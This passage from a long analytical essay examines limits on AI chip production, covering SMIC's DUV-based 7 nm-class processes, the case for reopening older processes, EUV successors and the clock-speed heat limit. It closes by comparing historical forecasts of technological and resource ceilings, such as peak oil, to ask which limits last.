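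The best public evidence on the third version, N+3, comes from *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner, 2026), for which Patel's firm, SemiAnalysis, took apart a Huawei Kirin 9030 phone processor. Its finest wires are 32.5 nanometres apart, closer than the 36 nanometres in Intel's latest laptop processors. The spacing suggests quadruple patterning, in which SMIC would print lines 130 nanometres apart, far above the optical limit, and double their number twice. SMIC fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, 5 percent more than TSMC's N6, a 7 nm-class process that uses EUV.

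SMIC reaches this density with a more complex process than TSMC's N6, which needs only double patterning for the corresponding wires. The chip is also inefficient. One of Apple's low-power cores does 20 percent more work than Huawei's fastest core while drawing 1 watt instead of 4.5, which makes it more than five times as efficient. Some of the gap comes from Huawei's designs and some from Apple's use of a newer TSMC process, so it overstates the efficiency lost by doing without EUV. The STEEL Team and colleagues estimate that SMIC could match the density of TSMC's 5 nm process with the next version of its own, but that this step would be harder, slower and more expensive than the last.

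A phone processor is also much easier to make than an AI chip, because it is smaller and so less likely to contain one of the defects scattered over the wafer. The Kirin 9030 measures about 140 square millimetres. If 70 percent of chips that size have no defects, about 17 percent of chips five times as large would have none (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17). The usable share would be higher, because designers can switch off faulty parts of an AI chip and sell the rest. In *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026), TechInsights expects low yields on large dies to make N+3 unviable for data-centre AI chips. But it made that judgement in March about a new process, and yields usually improve with practice.

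Neither company publishes how many AI chips it makes, and the indirect evidence points to a severe shortage:

- **Competition for wafers.** Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, regard manufacturing capacity as a more immediate constraint on China's AI chips than design ability.
- **Full factories.** SMIC ran at 93.7 percent of capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and was raising prices, according to James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*.
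- **Unmet demand.** In September, Huawei's rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, admitted that the company couldn't satisfy demand even within China, according to SETN's *中國輝達？華為喊AI晶片將提前上市 專家潑冷水：「它」規模縮水* (2026).

Huawei's September announcements show how far chip design is ahead of manufacturing. Peddie (2026) reports in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that the company brought forward the training version of its next AI chip, the Ascend 960, by three quarters. But Huawei also cut the largest planned cluster from 15,488 of these chips to 4,096. Experts quoted by SETN attribute the cut to shortages of manufacturing capacity and high-bandwidth memory. Cluster size is only weak evidence of total output, since Huawei could build more of the smaller clusters.

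SMIC's revenue gives a very rough upper bound on how many 7 nm-class wafers it sells. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) reports revenue of $3.19 billion for the third quarter, or about $12.8 billion a year at that rate. If half of that came from 7 nm-class wafers at $10,000 each, SMIC would sell about 640,000 of them a year. The price is a guess, and half is probably much too high, because SMIC also sells many simpler chips. Some of the advanced wafers are also used for phone chips.

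Output may grow faster than SMIC does. According to the SemiAnalysis teardown, SMIC is licensing its two latest 7 nm-class processes to another Chinese manufacturer, Hua Hong, at the government's direction. Hua Hong will still have to raise its own yields.

### The case for reopening older processes

Dwarkesh Patel suggested in the interview that the rest of the world could do the same if EUV machines ran short. Nvidia's A100, a 7 nm chip from 2020, performs about 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and the newer B100 performs a little over 1,000 trillion. Some of that threefold gain came from better design, which engineers could repeat on the 7 nm process. He guessed that the world makes about as many 7 nm wafers as 3 nm ones, some 150,000 a month, and that each 7 nm wafer might deliver half as much computing. Using them for AI might then add 50 or 100 gigawatts.

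Dylan Patel replied that this could happen if computing became valuable enough to justify the extra cost and power, but he thought it unlikely on a large scale. One objection is that the comparison makes the A100 look better than it should, because Nvidia designed that chip for 16-bit arithmetic. Nvidia designs its newest chips mainly for 4-bit and 6-bit arithmetic, which is faster and precise enough for much AI work.

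The more serious objection is that chips made on an older process have to send more of their data over slow links. A large AI model runs on many chips at once, and an older process fits less computing on each chip, so more data has to travel between chips. Data moves within one chip at tens of terabytes a second or more, but at only around one terabyte a second between neighbouring chips and a tenth of a terabyte a second between racks. Patel gives the example of two generations of Nvidia chips, Hopper and Blackwell. Blackwell's raw speed is only two or three times higher, but it performs about 20 times better when serving certain Chinese AI models at 100 tokens (word fragments) a second.

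That example also counts against Patel's case. Hopper and Blackwell use the same generation of manufacturing process, so the 20-fold difference must come from design, networking and packaging. Engineers could apply some of those improvements to a new 7 nm chip, for instance by joining several dies in one package, as Huawei has done. Patel accepts this but says other improvements are impossible on 7 nm, and adds that any packaging improvement would help 3 nm chips too. But if EUV machines limit the supply of 3 nm chips, the alternative to a 7 nm chip will be no chip, not a 3 nm one.

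Rental prices suggest that AI companies would accept older hardware. Patel knows of some that signed two- to three-year contracts for H100s at up to $2.40 an hour, when the chip was more than three years old. Each H100 costs about $1.40 an hour to own and run.

### Matching one gigawatt with 7 nm chips

A rough calculation shows how much the older process could contribute. It starts from the 55,000 wafers of 3 nm logic in a gigawatt of Rubin and rests on four assumptions:

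- **Computing per wafer.** Patel puts Rubin at about 5,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second. It has two large dies, so each does about eight times as much as an A100. Reusing the A100's design would therefore take about eight times as many wafers. Dwarkesh Patel's guess implies twice as many, and four times is a plausible value for a new design.
- **Power.** Epoch AI's estimate that AI hardware becomes 40 percent more efficient each year implies a 7.5-fold gain between 2020 and 2026. The table uses the same factors of two, four and eight for power as for wafers.
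- **Exposures.** Each 7 nm wafer needs 34 immersion exposures, as in ASML's count.
- **Machines.** An immersion machine averages 200 wafers an hour and runs 90 percent of the time, which gives about 1.58 million exposures a year.

| Wafers and power compared with Rubin | 7 nm wafers | DUV exposures | Immersion machines | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as much | 110,000 | 3.7 million | 2.4 | 2 gigawatts |
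| Four times | 220,000 | 7.5 million | 4.7 | 4 gigawatts |
| Eight times | 440,000 | 15 million | 9.5 | 8 gigawatts |

The table counts only raw arithmetic, so losses from communication between chips would push the true figures up.

Immersion machines are unlikely to be the main obstacle. LaPedus reports in *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production* that ASML plans to raise its capacity for making them by 30 percent next year. At 4.7 machines per gigawatt, the roughly 130 due to ship in 2026 could expose enough wafers each year to match 27 gigawatts of Rubin, if nobody else needed the machines.

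The existing fabs are a tighter limit. If they produced 150,000 wafers of 7 nm chips a month, or 1.8 million a year, and every wafer went to AI, the chips would draw about 33 gigawatts, fairly close to Dwarkesh Patel's lower figure. But they would do only as much computing as 4 to 16 gigawatts of Rubin, or 2 to 8 percent of the 200-gigawatt ceiling. SMIC's 640,000 wafers, a generous figure, would match about 3 gigawatts of Rubin at the middle factor.

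At that factor, adding the equivalent of 50 gigawatts of Rubin would take 11 million wafers a year, or more than 900,000 a month. Patel points out that no company makes a million wafers a month on any one process. The chips would also draw 200 gigawatts, twice what Ostrovsky projects for all US AI in 2030. Chipmakers would have to build most of the fabs, which takes two to three years, and would need far more packaging for the extra dies.

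They would also need EUV for the memory. Logic accounts for only about three fifths of the EUV exposures behind a gigawatt of Rubin, so even with all of it moved to DUV, each gigawatt would still need about 1.4 EUV machines. Memory makers could return to DUV as well. The SemiAnalysis teardown found that some of Huawei's phones use memory from the Chinese company CXMT, which is about as dense as foreign memory one generation behind what Samsung has shipped in volume since 2022. Returning to DUV would again take more wafers for the same amount of memory, in a market that is already short of clean rooms.

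TSMC is moving in the opposite direction. An analyst quoted by LaPedus says the company is converting some of its 28 nm production in Taiwan to 3 nm. As long as TSMC can get EUV machines, it can produce far more computing from a clean room full of 3 nm equipment than from one full of 7 nm equipment.

### High-NA EUV and other successors

EUV also has a single-exposure limit. Ordinary EUV machines use 13.5-nanometre light and have an aperture of 0.33, so the smallest possible half-pitch is about 10 nanometres. High NA machines have an aperture of 0.55, which lowers the limit to about 6 nanometres, though ASML quotes a practical resolution of 8. Chipmakers already use multi-patterning with EUV to print finer patterns than an ordinary EUV machine can print in one exposure. SemiAnalysis reports that, for one set of wires at Intel, a single High NA exposure replaced an EUV multi-patterning scheme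 that took more than 40 process steps.

High NA has kept much closer to its schedule than the first EUV machines did. In 2022, ASML expected to ship the first High NA machines at the end of 2023 and to see them in volume production in 2025. Yen's *EUV lithography* dates their availability to 2024, and Intel's first volume products followed in 2026. ASML already had a working light source this time, so it mainly had to change the optics.

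Price is now the bigger obstacle to adopting High NA machines, which cost about $400 million each. TSMC considers them too expensive to adopt soon and will keep extending its ordinary EUV machines, just as chipmakers kept using immersion machines for any layer where EUV didn't replace enough masks.

Other successors have made less progress. For 2019 to 2025, the 2011 roadmap listed light with a wavelength of about 6 nanometres, electron beams that write without a mask, stamps that press the pattern into the resist, and materials that arrange themselves into patterns. None has displaced EUV in advanced logic, probably because, as the roadmap noted, the industry can afford to develop the machines, masks and resists for only one or two technologies at a time. Six-nanometre light would have needed a new source and new masks just as EUV's were beginning to work.

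China has a stronger reason to pay for an alternative. All of its 7 nm capacity still runs on ASML's DUV machines. Patel is confident that China will make its own DUV machines by 2030, perhaps 100 a year, though he calls that number "a shot in the dark". He also expects China to have working EUV machines by then, but not to produce them in quantity. ASML shipped its first pre-production EUV machine in 2010, and it took nine years for the technology to produce chips in volume. Chinese engineers may be quicker because they know which approach worked, but a machine that first works in 2030 would probably print few AI chips before the mid-2030s.

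## Processor clock speed and the heat limit

The chip industry's forecasts of processor speed were too optimistic, whereas the lithography forecasts were too pessimistic. A processor's clock sends out regular pulses that synchronize its circuits. Around 2000, Intel and the industry's roadmap forecast that clock speeds would rise from about 1 gigahertz (a billion pulses a second) to 10 or more within a decade. But speeds levelled off at 3 to 4 gigahertz from about 2004, because faster chips would have run too hot.

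### Why smaller transistors stopped running cool

A chip uses power each time its circuits switch:

*power = capacitance × voltage² × frequency*

In 1974, Robert Dennard of IBM and his colleagues worked out that if engineers shrink a transistor and lower its voltage by the same factor, its power use falls in proportion to its area. The power per square centimetre therefore stays constant. Engineers call this Dennard scaling.

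Suppose every dimension shrinks by 30 percent, so that twice as many transistors fit in the same area. The table gives each quantity as a multiple of its old value.

| Quantity | Voltage also falls 30 percent | Voltage stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit of area | 2 | 2 |
| Capacitance of each | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Voltage² | 0.5 | 1 |
| Frequency | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Power per unit of area | 1 | 2 |

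At a fixed voltage, five such shrinks would raise the power per unit of area 32-fold. The transistors could also switch faster than the table assumes. If designers use all of that speed, power per unit of area rises as the cube of the scaling factor, according to the National Academies' *Computers of the Future*. That works out to about 2.8-fold per shrink.

Voltage stopped falling because transistors leak. A transistor turns on when its gate voltage passes a threshold. Semiconductor Digest's *2007 International Technology Roadmap* explains that the current a transistor can deliver depends on the gap between the supply voltage and this threshold. Engineers who lower the supply voltage must therefore also lower the threshold or accept a slower chip. But even below the threshold, heat gives some electrons enough energy to get through, and this leakage grows exponentially as the threshold falls.

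*ITRS-2001 Overview* (Kahng, 2002) reproduces the roadmap's tables, which show how steeply leakage was projected to rise. The threshold voltage would fall from 0.19 volts in 2001 to 0.09 in 2005, and leakage would rise 30-fold. By 2016, the supply voltage would fall from 1.2 volts to 0.4, and leakage would be a thousand times its 2001 level.

Chipmakers did not accept that much leakage. Markov reports that supply voltages had stabilised at 0.5 to 2 volts by 2014. A chip at 1 volt uses 6.25 times as much switching power as it would at 0.4 volts.

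Electrons also leaked through the insulating layer under the gate, which was only a few atoms thick. Engineers solved that problem with new insulator and gate materials that allowed a thicker layer (Intel, 2007). The leakage below the threshold voltage remained, because it depends on temperature and no insulator can remove it.

### The forecasts of 10 gigahertz

Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's architecture chief, predicted in *Microprocessors for the New Millennium* (2001) that processors would run at 20 to 30 gigahertz by 2010. Intel had some reason for confidence. In 1989, its engineers had forecast that a processor in 2000 would run at just over 250 megahertz, but by 2000 the Pentium III ran at 1 gigahertz. Gelsinger recalled this underestimate before making his own prediction.

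Others at the time expected much the same. Bekker (2000) reported in *Intel Keeps Up with Big Blue in Chip Race* that Intel planned 10-gigahertz processors within five to ten years, and AnandTech's *10GHz by 2005 running at < 1 volt* predicted 8 to 10 gigahertz within five years. In June 2001, Intel announced an experimental transistor that it said would allow speeds approaching 20 gigahertz in about 2007 (Intel, 2001).

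The table compares these forecasts with 4 gigahertz, the top of Markov's range for 45-nanometre chips, which Intel planned for 2007.

| Forecast | For | Gigahertz | Multiple of 4 gigahertz |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnandTech, 2000 | 2005 | 8–10 | 2–2.5 |
| Intel, December 2000 | 2005–2010 | 10 | 2.5 |
| Gelsinger, February 2001 | 2010 | 20–30 | 5–7.5 |
| Intel, June 2001 | 2007 | Nearly 20 | 5 |
| Industry roadmap, 2001 | 2007 | 6.7 | 1.7 |
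| Industry roadmap, 2001 | 2010 | 11.5 | 2.9 |

The plateau came within four years of most of these forecasts. In October 2004, Intel dropped its plan for a 4-gigahertz Pentium 4 (Singer 2004, *Intel Abandons 4GHz Pentium Plans*). Its fastest chip at the time ran at 3.4 gigahertz, and the company turned to chips with two processors, or cores.

Running a processor at a higher clock speed produces much more heat. Circuits need a higher voltage to switch faster, and if voltage rises in proportion to frequency, power rises with the cube of the clock speed. Going from 4 to 10 gigahertz on the same transistors would then take about 16 times the power (2.5³), raising a 100-watt chip to about 1,600 watts.

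The forecasters knew about the heat. Gelsinger's paper projected that power would become "prohibitively large" if existing trends continued. In The Register's *Intel touts Alpha, IBM designs to beat 'hotter than reactor' chips* (2001), he warned that, unless designs changed, chips would match the heat of a nuclear reactor by about 2010 and that of the sun's surface by 2015. He proposed the right remedies, including several processors on one chip and special-purpose circuits, but kept the forecast of 20 to 30 gigahertz. Later that year, Gerald Marcyk of Intel also described power, heat and leakage as "fundamental problems", according to Scoop's *Breakthrough In Chip Transistor Design* (2001), but he still aimed for ten times the speed with no increase in power.

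Part of the earlier growth also came from dividing each instruction into more, shorter steps, so that less work had to fit between two clock pulses. Kahng explains that clock speeds had doubled with each generation because smaller transistors gave a factor of 1.4 and shorter steps gave another 1.4. But each step adds overhead, so this source of growth was running out. The Pentium 4 took the approach very far. An Intel spokesman said its design could reach 10 gigahertz in its lifetime, but bit-tech's *Marketing blunders of our time* blames the same design for terrible heat problems and poor performance.

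The roadmap was still too optimistic, even though it had already dropped the assumption that clock speeds would double every generation. It is fair to call its numbers targets, and Kahng lists "requirement" against "prediction" as one of the tensions in writing it. But other people used the numbers as forecasts. The source note to *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic*, a chart by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, even lists the roadmap's projections as the "data" for 2001 to 2016. The projection for 2016 was a target of 28.8 gigahertz.

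By 2007, *The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (ITRS, 2007) had cut its forecast for clock speed growth to about 8 percent a year, starting from 4.7 gigahertz. It lists power consumption as an "urgent, short-term challenge". Even at the reduced growth rate, clock speeds would have reached about 8 gigahertz by 2014, twice what Markov found.

### More processors instead of faster ones

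Two slower cores can do more work than one fast core for about the same power. If each of two cores runs at 80 percent of the original voltage and clock speed, together they use 2 × 0.8³, or about 1.02, times the original power. They can do up to 1.6 times the work if it divides evenly between them.

Using the extra transistors for one bigger core would achieve less than using them for more cores. Gelsinger cites Pollack's rule, a rule of thumb that a core's performance grows roughly with the square root of its area. Doubling a core's area makes it about 1.4 times as fast, while adding a second core can nearly double the output on suitable work.

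Graphics processors take this approach much further, with thousands of simple arithmetic units working at once. Gelsinger had also predicted a trillion operations a second by 2010, which graphics processors achieved but ordinary processors did not. Nvidia's A100 runs at about 1.4 gigahertz, slower than a Pentium 4 of 2001, but it completes about 220,000 16-bit operations per clock pulse.

Specialised chips gain even more on the tasks they suit. Markov cites a 100-fold speedup for simulating biological molecules and a 500-fold efficiency gain for video decoding. But these chips are expensive to design, and many become useless when the algorithm changes.

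The power a single chip may draw has also gone up. The 2007 roadmap treated 200 watts as the affordable maximum, but an H100 draws up to 700 watts, and AI companies pay for the cooling. They get far more computing by using that power to run more circuits than by raising the clock speed.

Much of the work of adapting to this change fell to programmers. Until about 2004, existing programs ran faster on each new processor without modification. In September 2004, Intel's Paul Otellini presented "pervasive parallelism" as an opportunity for the industry (Intel's *Keynote Transcript*). To use it, programmers had to find work that could run in parallel, divide it among the cores, keep the cores from corrupting shared data, and track down errors that appear only when two operations happen in an unlucky order. In 2007, ITRS listed programming multiple processors as a difficulty. Markov adds that the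 effort spent on software was growing faster than that spent on hardware.

Some tasks gained little however much effort went into them. Amdahl's law, from 1967, gives the speedup from N processors when a fraction p of the running time can be divided among them:

*speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/N)*

If 90 percent of a program can run in parallel, 16 processors make it 6.4 times as fast, and no number of processors makes it more than 10 times as fast. If only half can, 16 processors make it 1.9 times as fast. Programs in which each step needs the result of the previous one benefit least from extra processors.

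The usual reply to Amdahl is that people with more processors solve bigger problems. John Gustafson argued in 1988 that the parallel part of the work often grows with the machine, as it does when a search engine looks through more pages. AI training fits this description well because it mostly multiplies large matrices, and many arithmetic units can share that work. A language model answering a single user benefits less because it normally generates tokens one at a time, each depending on those before it. Extra chips therefore speed up one answer much less than they increase the number of users a company can serve.

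### A minimum transistor size that failed

Transistors themselves kept shrinking, well past a limit that two physicists at Caltech had calculated. In 1972, Hoeneisen and Mead's *Fundamental limitations in microelectronics* put the minimum length of a transistor of the type now used in processors at roughly 0.2 microns (200 nanometres), far smaller than anything in production at the time.

Two effects limit how small a transistor can be. If the insulator under the gate is too thin, the voltage across it breaks it down. If the two ends of the transistor are too close together, current flows between them even when the gate is off. Both effects weaken as the voltage falls, so the minimum size depends on the voltage and the materials as well as on physics.

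By November 2000, Intel had a manufacturing process with 70-nanometre gates and an insulator 1.5 nanometres thick, so the limit had lasted less than 28 years. Mead (1994), in *Scaling of MOS Technology to Submicrometer Feature Sizes*, had already revisited the limit and lowered it well below the first figure. Later designs wrapped the gate around a thin fin of silicon, which controls the current better and allows a thicker insulator.

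The 1972 forecast was still good by the standards of its field. It pointed to decades of further shrinking when many experts, as the lithographers' forecasts show, expected progress to stop at about 1 micron. Hoeneisen and Mead also wrote that power dissipation would limit either the frequency of circuits or their density. They considered this limit less important in setting the minimum size, but it stopped clock speeds from rising three decades later.

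### Markov's loose and tight limits

In a 2014 review in *Nature*, Markov examined which limits on computing obstruct real machines. He found that engineers can often get round the limits of a particular technology, while limits on energy derived from first principles are too loose to matter. For example, Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, could continue for another 150 or 600 years according to two calculations based on fundamental constants, but only 10 to 20 years according to the industry's roadmap.

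The heat limit on clock speed is a limit of a particular technology, and Markov says such limits tend to reflect trade-offs. Engineers could lower the supply voltage to around 0.2 volts, about a fifth of what was usual in 2014. Some circuits that run near or below the threshold voltage use 100 times less energy, but they are slow. A 10-gigahertz processor is also physically possible if its owner will pay for the power and cooling. The limit has held for more than twenty years because buyers could get more computing for their money in other ways, and few had a reason to pay for a faster clock.

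Markov's expectations show how hard it is to judge such trade-offs in advance. He repeated a warning that chips would soon have to keep 99 percent of their circuits switched off to avoid overheating. He also thought that, once Moore's law ended, specialised chips would probably use less advanced manufacturing. So far, though, Google and Amazon buy advanced 3 nm wafers for their own AI chips.

The tightest limit in the review concerns distance. At 10 gigahertz, light travels only 3 centimetres between pulses, and signals in a chip's thin wires are much slower. In 1988, David Fisher showed that the finite speed of signals limits what any number of processors can achieve. In t steps, a signal on a flat chip can reach at most about t² processors, and each can do at most t steps of work, for a total of about t³. A task that takes one processor a trillion steps therefore needs at least about 10,000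 steps on a flat machine of any size. In three dimensions the total is about t⁴, and the minimum falls to about 1,000 steps. Stacking two or three layers of circuits, as chipmakers were doing when Markov wrote, doesn't bring that gain, which requires an unlimited number of layers.

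## What broke the ceilings, what held, and how long it took

The table lists the earlier forecasts alongside Patel's EUV estimate. The third column compares each outcome with its forecast, and the years run from the forecast date.

| Forecast | Kind of limit | Missed by | Years until it gave way | Way round it | Cost | Did the wanted output grow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubbert, 1956: US oil peaks at 3 billion barrels a year | Finite stock | 1.2× in 1970, 12× for 2025 | 62, to pass the 1970 record | Tight oil | New wells need $63–69 a barrel | Not in the US from 1970 to 2008 |
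| Hubbert, 1956: US gas peaks at 14 trillion cubic feet a year | Finite stock | More than 2.5× | Under 17, then a stall from 1973 to 2011 | Ordinary wells, then fracturing | Coal and nuclear plants built to save gas | Yes, after a 38-year gap |
| *The Limits to Growth*, 1972: copper lasts 21 to 48 years | Finite stock | 6× | At most 48 | Exploration, better mining | Unclear | Yes |
| Hoeneisen and Mead, 1972: no transistor shorter than 200 nm | Physics with assumed materials and voltage | 2.9× by 2000 | Under 28 | Lower voltage, thinner insulators | More leakage | Yes |
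| Lithographers, late 1970s: light prints nothing below 1,440 nm | Engineering values | 39× | About 10 | Larger apertures, better processes | Machines 1,000 times dearer than in 1968 | Yes |
| Optics: no half-pitch below 36 nm in one exposure at 193 nm | Physical law | Not passed | Still holds | Multi-patterning | More steps, lower yields | Yes |
| Huber and Mills, 1999: computing takes half the US grid by 2009 | Conversion factor | 4× in the starting figure | 10, the date they set | Efficiency | Little | Yes |
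| Intel, 2000: 10-gigahertz processors by 2010 | Heat, which the forecast underrated | Speeds 2.5× too high | Heat limit still holds | More cores | Rewritten software | Computing yes, clock speed no |
| Hallock and colleagues, lowest total, from 2002: conventional oil declines | Finite stock | Under 1% in 2012 | Held for about 20 so far | Deep-water, heavy and tight oil | Much higher spending per barrel | All oil yes, conventional no |
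| TSMC, 2024: 59,000 packaging wafers a month by the end of 2026 | Production rate | 1.5–2.4× | 1.3 | More capacity | Little | Yes |
| Epoch AI, 2024: 30 gigawatts for US AI in 2030 | Production rate | 3.3× if the trend continues | Probably 2.4 | Faster building, on-site gas | Local air pollution | Yes |
| Memory makers, 2026: shortage until at least 2028 | Production rate | Too early to tell | First new fabs due in 2027–28 | Diversion from phones and PCs | DRAM prices tripled | AI chips yes, phones no |
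| Patel, 2026: 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year | Production rate | Up to 1.6× on present evidence | Demand has not reached it | Faster machines, more machines, DUV | Unknown | Not yet tested |

TSMC's plan and Epoch AI's power estimate were expected values, so they were easier to beat than a true maximum. The size of a miss also depends on when one measures it. Chipmakers passed the lithographers' limit in about ten years, but the miss took thirty years to reach 39-fold.

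### Which limits last

The largest miss in the table, the lithographers' 39-fold error, came from using the engineering limits of the day in a formula that works well with physical limits. But engineering limits can last too. The heat limit on clock speed still holds because adding cores gave buyers a cheaper way to get more performance. Chipmakers who wanted denser chips had no such alternative to finer lines, and the makers of lenses, resists and chips all kept working on them. An engineering limit is most likely to fall when breaking it is the cheapest way to get more output.

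Once buyers commit money, limits on a production rate tend to last about as long as it takes to add capacity. TSMC exceeded its packaging plan about 15 months after the plan became public, roughly the time TrendForce expected the conversion of a display factory to take. US AI capacity will probably pass Epoch AI's estimate of 30 gigawatts a little over two years after the estimate was made. A data centre takes one to two years to build, although Amazon has built some in as little as eight months, according to Patel.

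But the commitment can come late. The first important new memory fabs will open more than three years after the first signs of demand. A rush of orders can also lengthen the lead time, as it has for gas turbines, whose buyers now face waits of nearly seven years. Announced lead times are unreliable for a technology that doesn't work yet. Chipmakers waited about three times as long for EUV as they had expected.

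Ceilings based on finite stocks have the most varied record. US oil output took 48 years to regain its 1970 level, while copper miners kept adding to their reserves. In *Methods of forecasting future oil supply*, Brandt (2009) attributes the 1970 peak to both depletion, which had made new domestic capacity too expensive, and the availability of cheap foreign oil. The limit on US output lasted partly because oil companies had no profitable way to use shale and American buyers could import oil instead. The limit on clock speed also lasted partly because buyers could avoid it.

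Output can also keep growing under an unchanged limit if manufacturers find a substitute for the constrained method or part, as chipmakers did with multi-patterning. This works only if the substitute does the same job. Ordinary DRAM, for example, is too slow to replace high-bandwidth memory in most AI chips.

### Four ways round a limit

Producers and buyers get past a ceiling by taking the input from other users, building more capacity, using less of the input per unit, or switching to something else. These methods differ greatly in price and in how long they take.

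Diverting supply from other users is usually the quickest way past a ceiling, because the factories already exist. AI buyers have to outbid other customers and wait for their contracts to run out. In 2025, AI designers used only about 12 percent of the world's advanced logic wafers, which left plenty to divert.

AI chip buyers can't always get more capacity by offering to pay more, though. Patel says TSMC has not been raising its prices, and prefers to give scarce 3 nm capacity to ordinary processors (CPUs) rather than AI chips because it expects steadier growth from CPUs. For example, TSMC is more willing to supply wafers for Amazon's Graviton CPU than for its Trainium AI chip. Diverting capacity to AI chips can also continue only until other users have none left to give up.

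New packaging capacity takes a little over a year to build, an advanced fab can take up to five, and someone has to pay before either produces anything. Long contracts shift part of the risk of that early spending from the supplier to the customer. In March 2026, Nvidia had about $90 billion in such contracts, according to Patel, and was negotiating three-year deals with memory makers. Buyers paid a little extra for packaging but much more for memory, where prices tripled while new fabs were still more than a year away.

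A better conversion factor often costs buyers little because it comes with equipment they would have bought anyway, but it takes time and a design with room to improve. In the 2010s, data centres got about 25 percent more work from each unit of electricity every year. At that rate, a fixed power supply supports twice as much computing after about three years, though some of those gains can happen only once.

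Some substitutes are ready almost immediately, some take decades, and some never arrive. Multi-patterning was ready when immersion machines reached their limit, so chipmakers hardly had to wait. Oil companies took about five decades after Hubbert's forecast to combine fracturing with horizontal drilling on a large scale. X-ray lithography never became good enough to serve as a substitute.

A working substitute can stay too small to matter for years. Brandt put the output of oil sands, very heavy oil, synthetic fuels and oil recovered with steam or carbon dioxide at a little over 2 million barrels a day in the mid-2000s, or about 2.5 percent of the world's liquid fuels. *Comparison of global oil supply forecasts* (Bentley, Miller and colleagues, 2009) cites a study of some 800 oil fields whose combined output was falling by 4.5 percent a year. If that rate applied worldwide, existing fields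 were losing about 3.6 million barrels a day each year. The substitutes would have had to grow by around 15 percent a year to replace even a tenth of that loss.

### The forecasts that nobody remembers

Averaging the misses in the table would not give a failure rate for ceilings in general, because these cases are not a random sample. Each is extensively documented, and people write more about a confident forecast that fails than about a dull one that comes true. A ceiling that leads a company to change its plans may leave no record.

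Timing adds to the bias because, as Bentley and colleagues point out, a pessimistic forecast can be proved wrong much sooner than an optimistic one. If one geologist in 2000 predicted an oil peak in 2005 and another predicted one in 2050, only the 2005 forecast could have failed by now.

Forecasts that came true can also become famous. Brandt found seven forecasts from the 1950s that put the peak of US oil output between 1960 and 1973. In five of them, the range included 1970, the actual year, but Hubbert's is the one people remember. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, since the forecasters probably relied on much the same drilling records. No forecaster who estimated the total for US oil put it above 200 billion barrels, but the country has now produced around 250 billion.

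Researchers can introduce a similar bias when they score their own work. Hallock and colleagues ran 12 scenarios with their lowest estimate of the world's conventional oil. The best of these was within 0.57 percent of actual output in 2012, while the best scenario with the middle estimate was 20 percent too high. But another of the 12 was about 40 percent too high, because it let each country's output grow faster and decline later. Someone choosing a single scenario in 2002 could easily have picked that one.

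The results by country are better evidence for the low estimate. Output was closest to that estimate's path in 30 of the 46 countries, which produced 77 percent of the oil in 2008. In eight countries, output matched or exceeded the path for the highest estimate.

### Reviews of peak-oil forecasts

The broadest review comes from UKERC, a government-funded British energy research centre, which examined more than 500 studies. The part by Bentley and colleagues lists 31 forecasts of world oil output from 1956 to 2005. Ten of those made before 1982 gave a date for a peak, a plateau or growing scarcity, and nine of them put it between 1990 and 2004. But world output in 2018 was well above its 2005 level.

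The early forecasts were wrong mainly about demand. When oil prices jumped in the 1970s, buyers used less oil and turned to other fuels, so the oil lasted longer. According to Bentley and colleagues, most of the early forecasts would have put the peak of conventional oil at around 2005 to 2010 if they had allowed for this. That is close to the 2005 peak that Hallock and colleagues measured. The correction relies on hindsight, but it suggests the early forecasters estimated the resource reasonably well but misjudged how fast people would use it.

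The reviewers also underestimated tight oil. Sorrell, Speirs and Bentley, summarising the UKERC work, concluded that conventional output would probably peak before 2030, with a significant risk of a peak before 2020. In 2013, Sorrell and Richard Miller wrote that tight oil was unlikely to change this conclusion much, as Common Dreams (2013) reported. US crude output was then partway through a rise that more than doubled it, largely because of tight oil. The reviewers may well have been right about conventional oil, but total supply kept growing.

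*Review of mathematical models of future oil supply* (Brandt, 2010) assessed 45 models from the previous century. Resilience's *A summary of Adam Brandt's "Review of Mathematical Models of Future Oil Supply"* (2010) quotes the verdict that existing models "have fared poorly in predicting global oil production". A close fit to past data did not guarantee a reliable forecast. In a 1981 test that Brandt describes, two different curves matched past output almost equally well but implied very different amounts of oil still to be produced.

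Brandt considers bottom-up models, which add up individual fields and projects, useful for forecasting about three to five years ahead. Most of the projects that matter in that period are already under way, so the modeller has little to guess. For later decades, the same model needs hundreds of assumptions about discoveries and recovery rates. Simple curves can at best predict the decade of a peak.

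British oil production shows the advantage of counting projects. In 1993, two researchers fitted a curve to past output and predicted that Britain would produce 15 to 70 million tonnes in 2000. It produced more than 130 million. Output had dipped temporarily after the Piper Alpha platform disaster, and the researchers' curve extended that dip into a lasting decline. A count of fields and equipment could have shown that output would recover.

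Brandt's figure of three to five years is still an expert's judgement. In 2009, Brandt found no published study comparing the accuracy of the broad types of model.

### Trends and expert judgement

Several of the failed ceilings assumed that technology would stand still. Researchers have tested more thoroughly how predictably technology improves, though for costs rather than maximum output.

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six forecasting formulas on cost and production data for 62 technologies. It fitted each formula to the data available at successive past dates and compared the forecasts with what happened next. Wright's law, under which costs fall by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles, did best. A general form of Moore's law, under which costs fall by a fixed percentage each year, was close behind.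 The two perform alike because production tends to grow exponentially. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that their errors usually have the same direction and a similar size, so agreement between them is weak evidence that a forecast is right.

Forecast errors grow quickly with time. From data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that home solar power would cost 6 cents a kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. The expected error grows from a factor of two in 2020 to a factor of about five in 2030.

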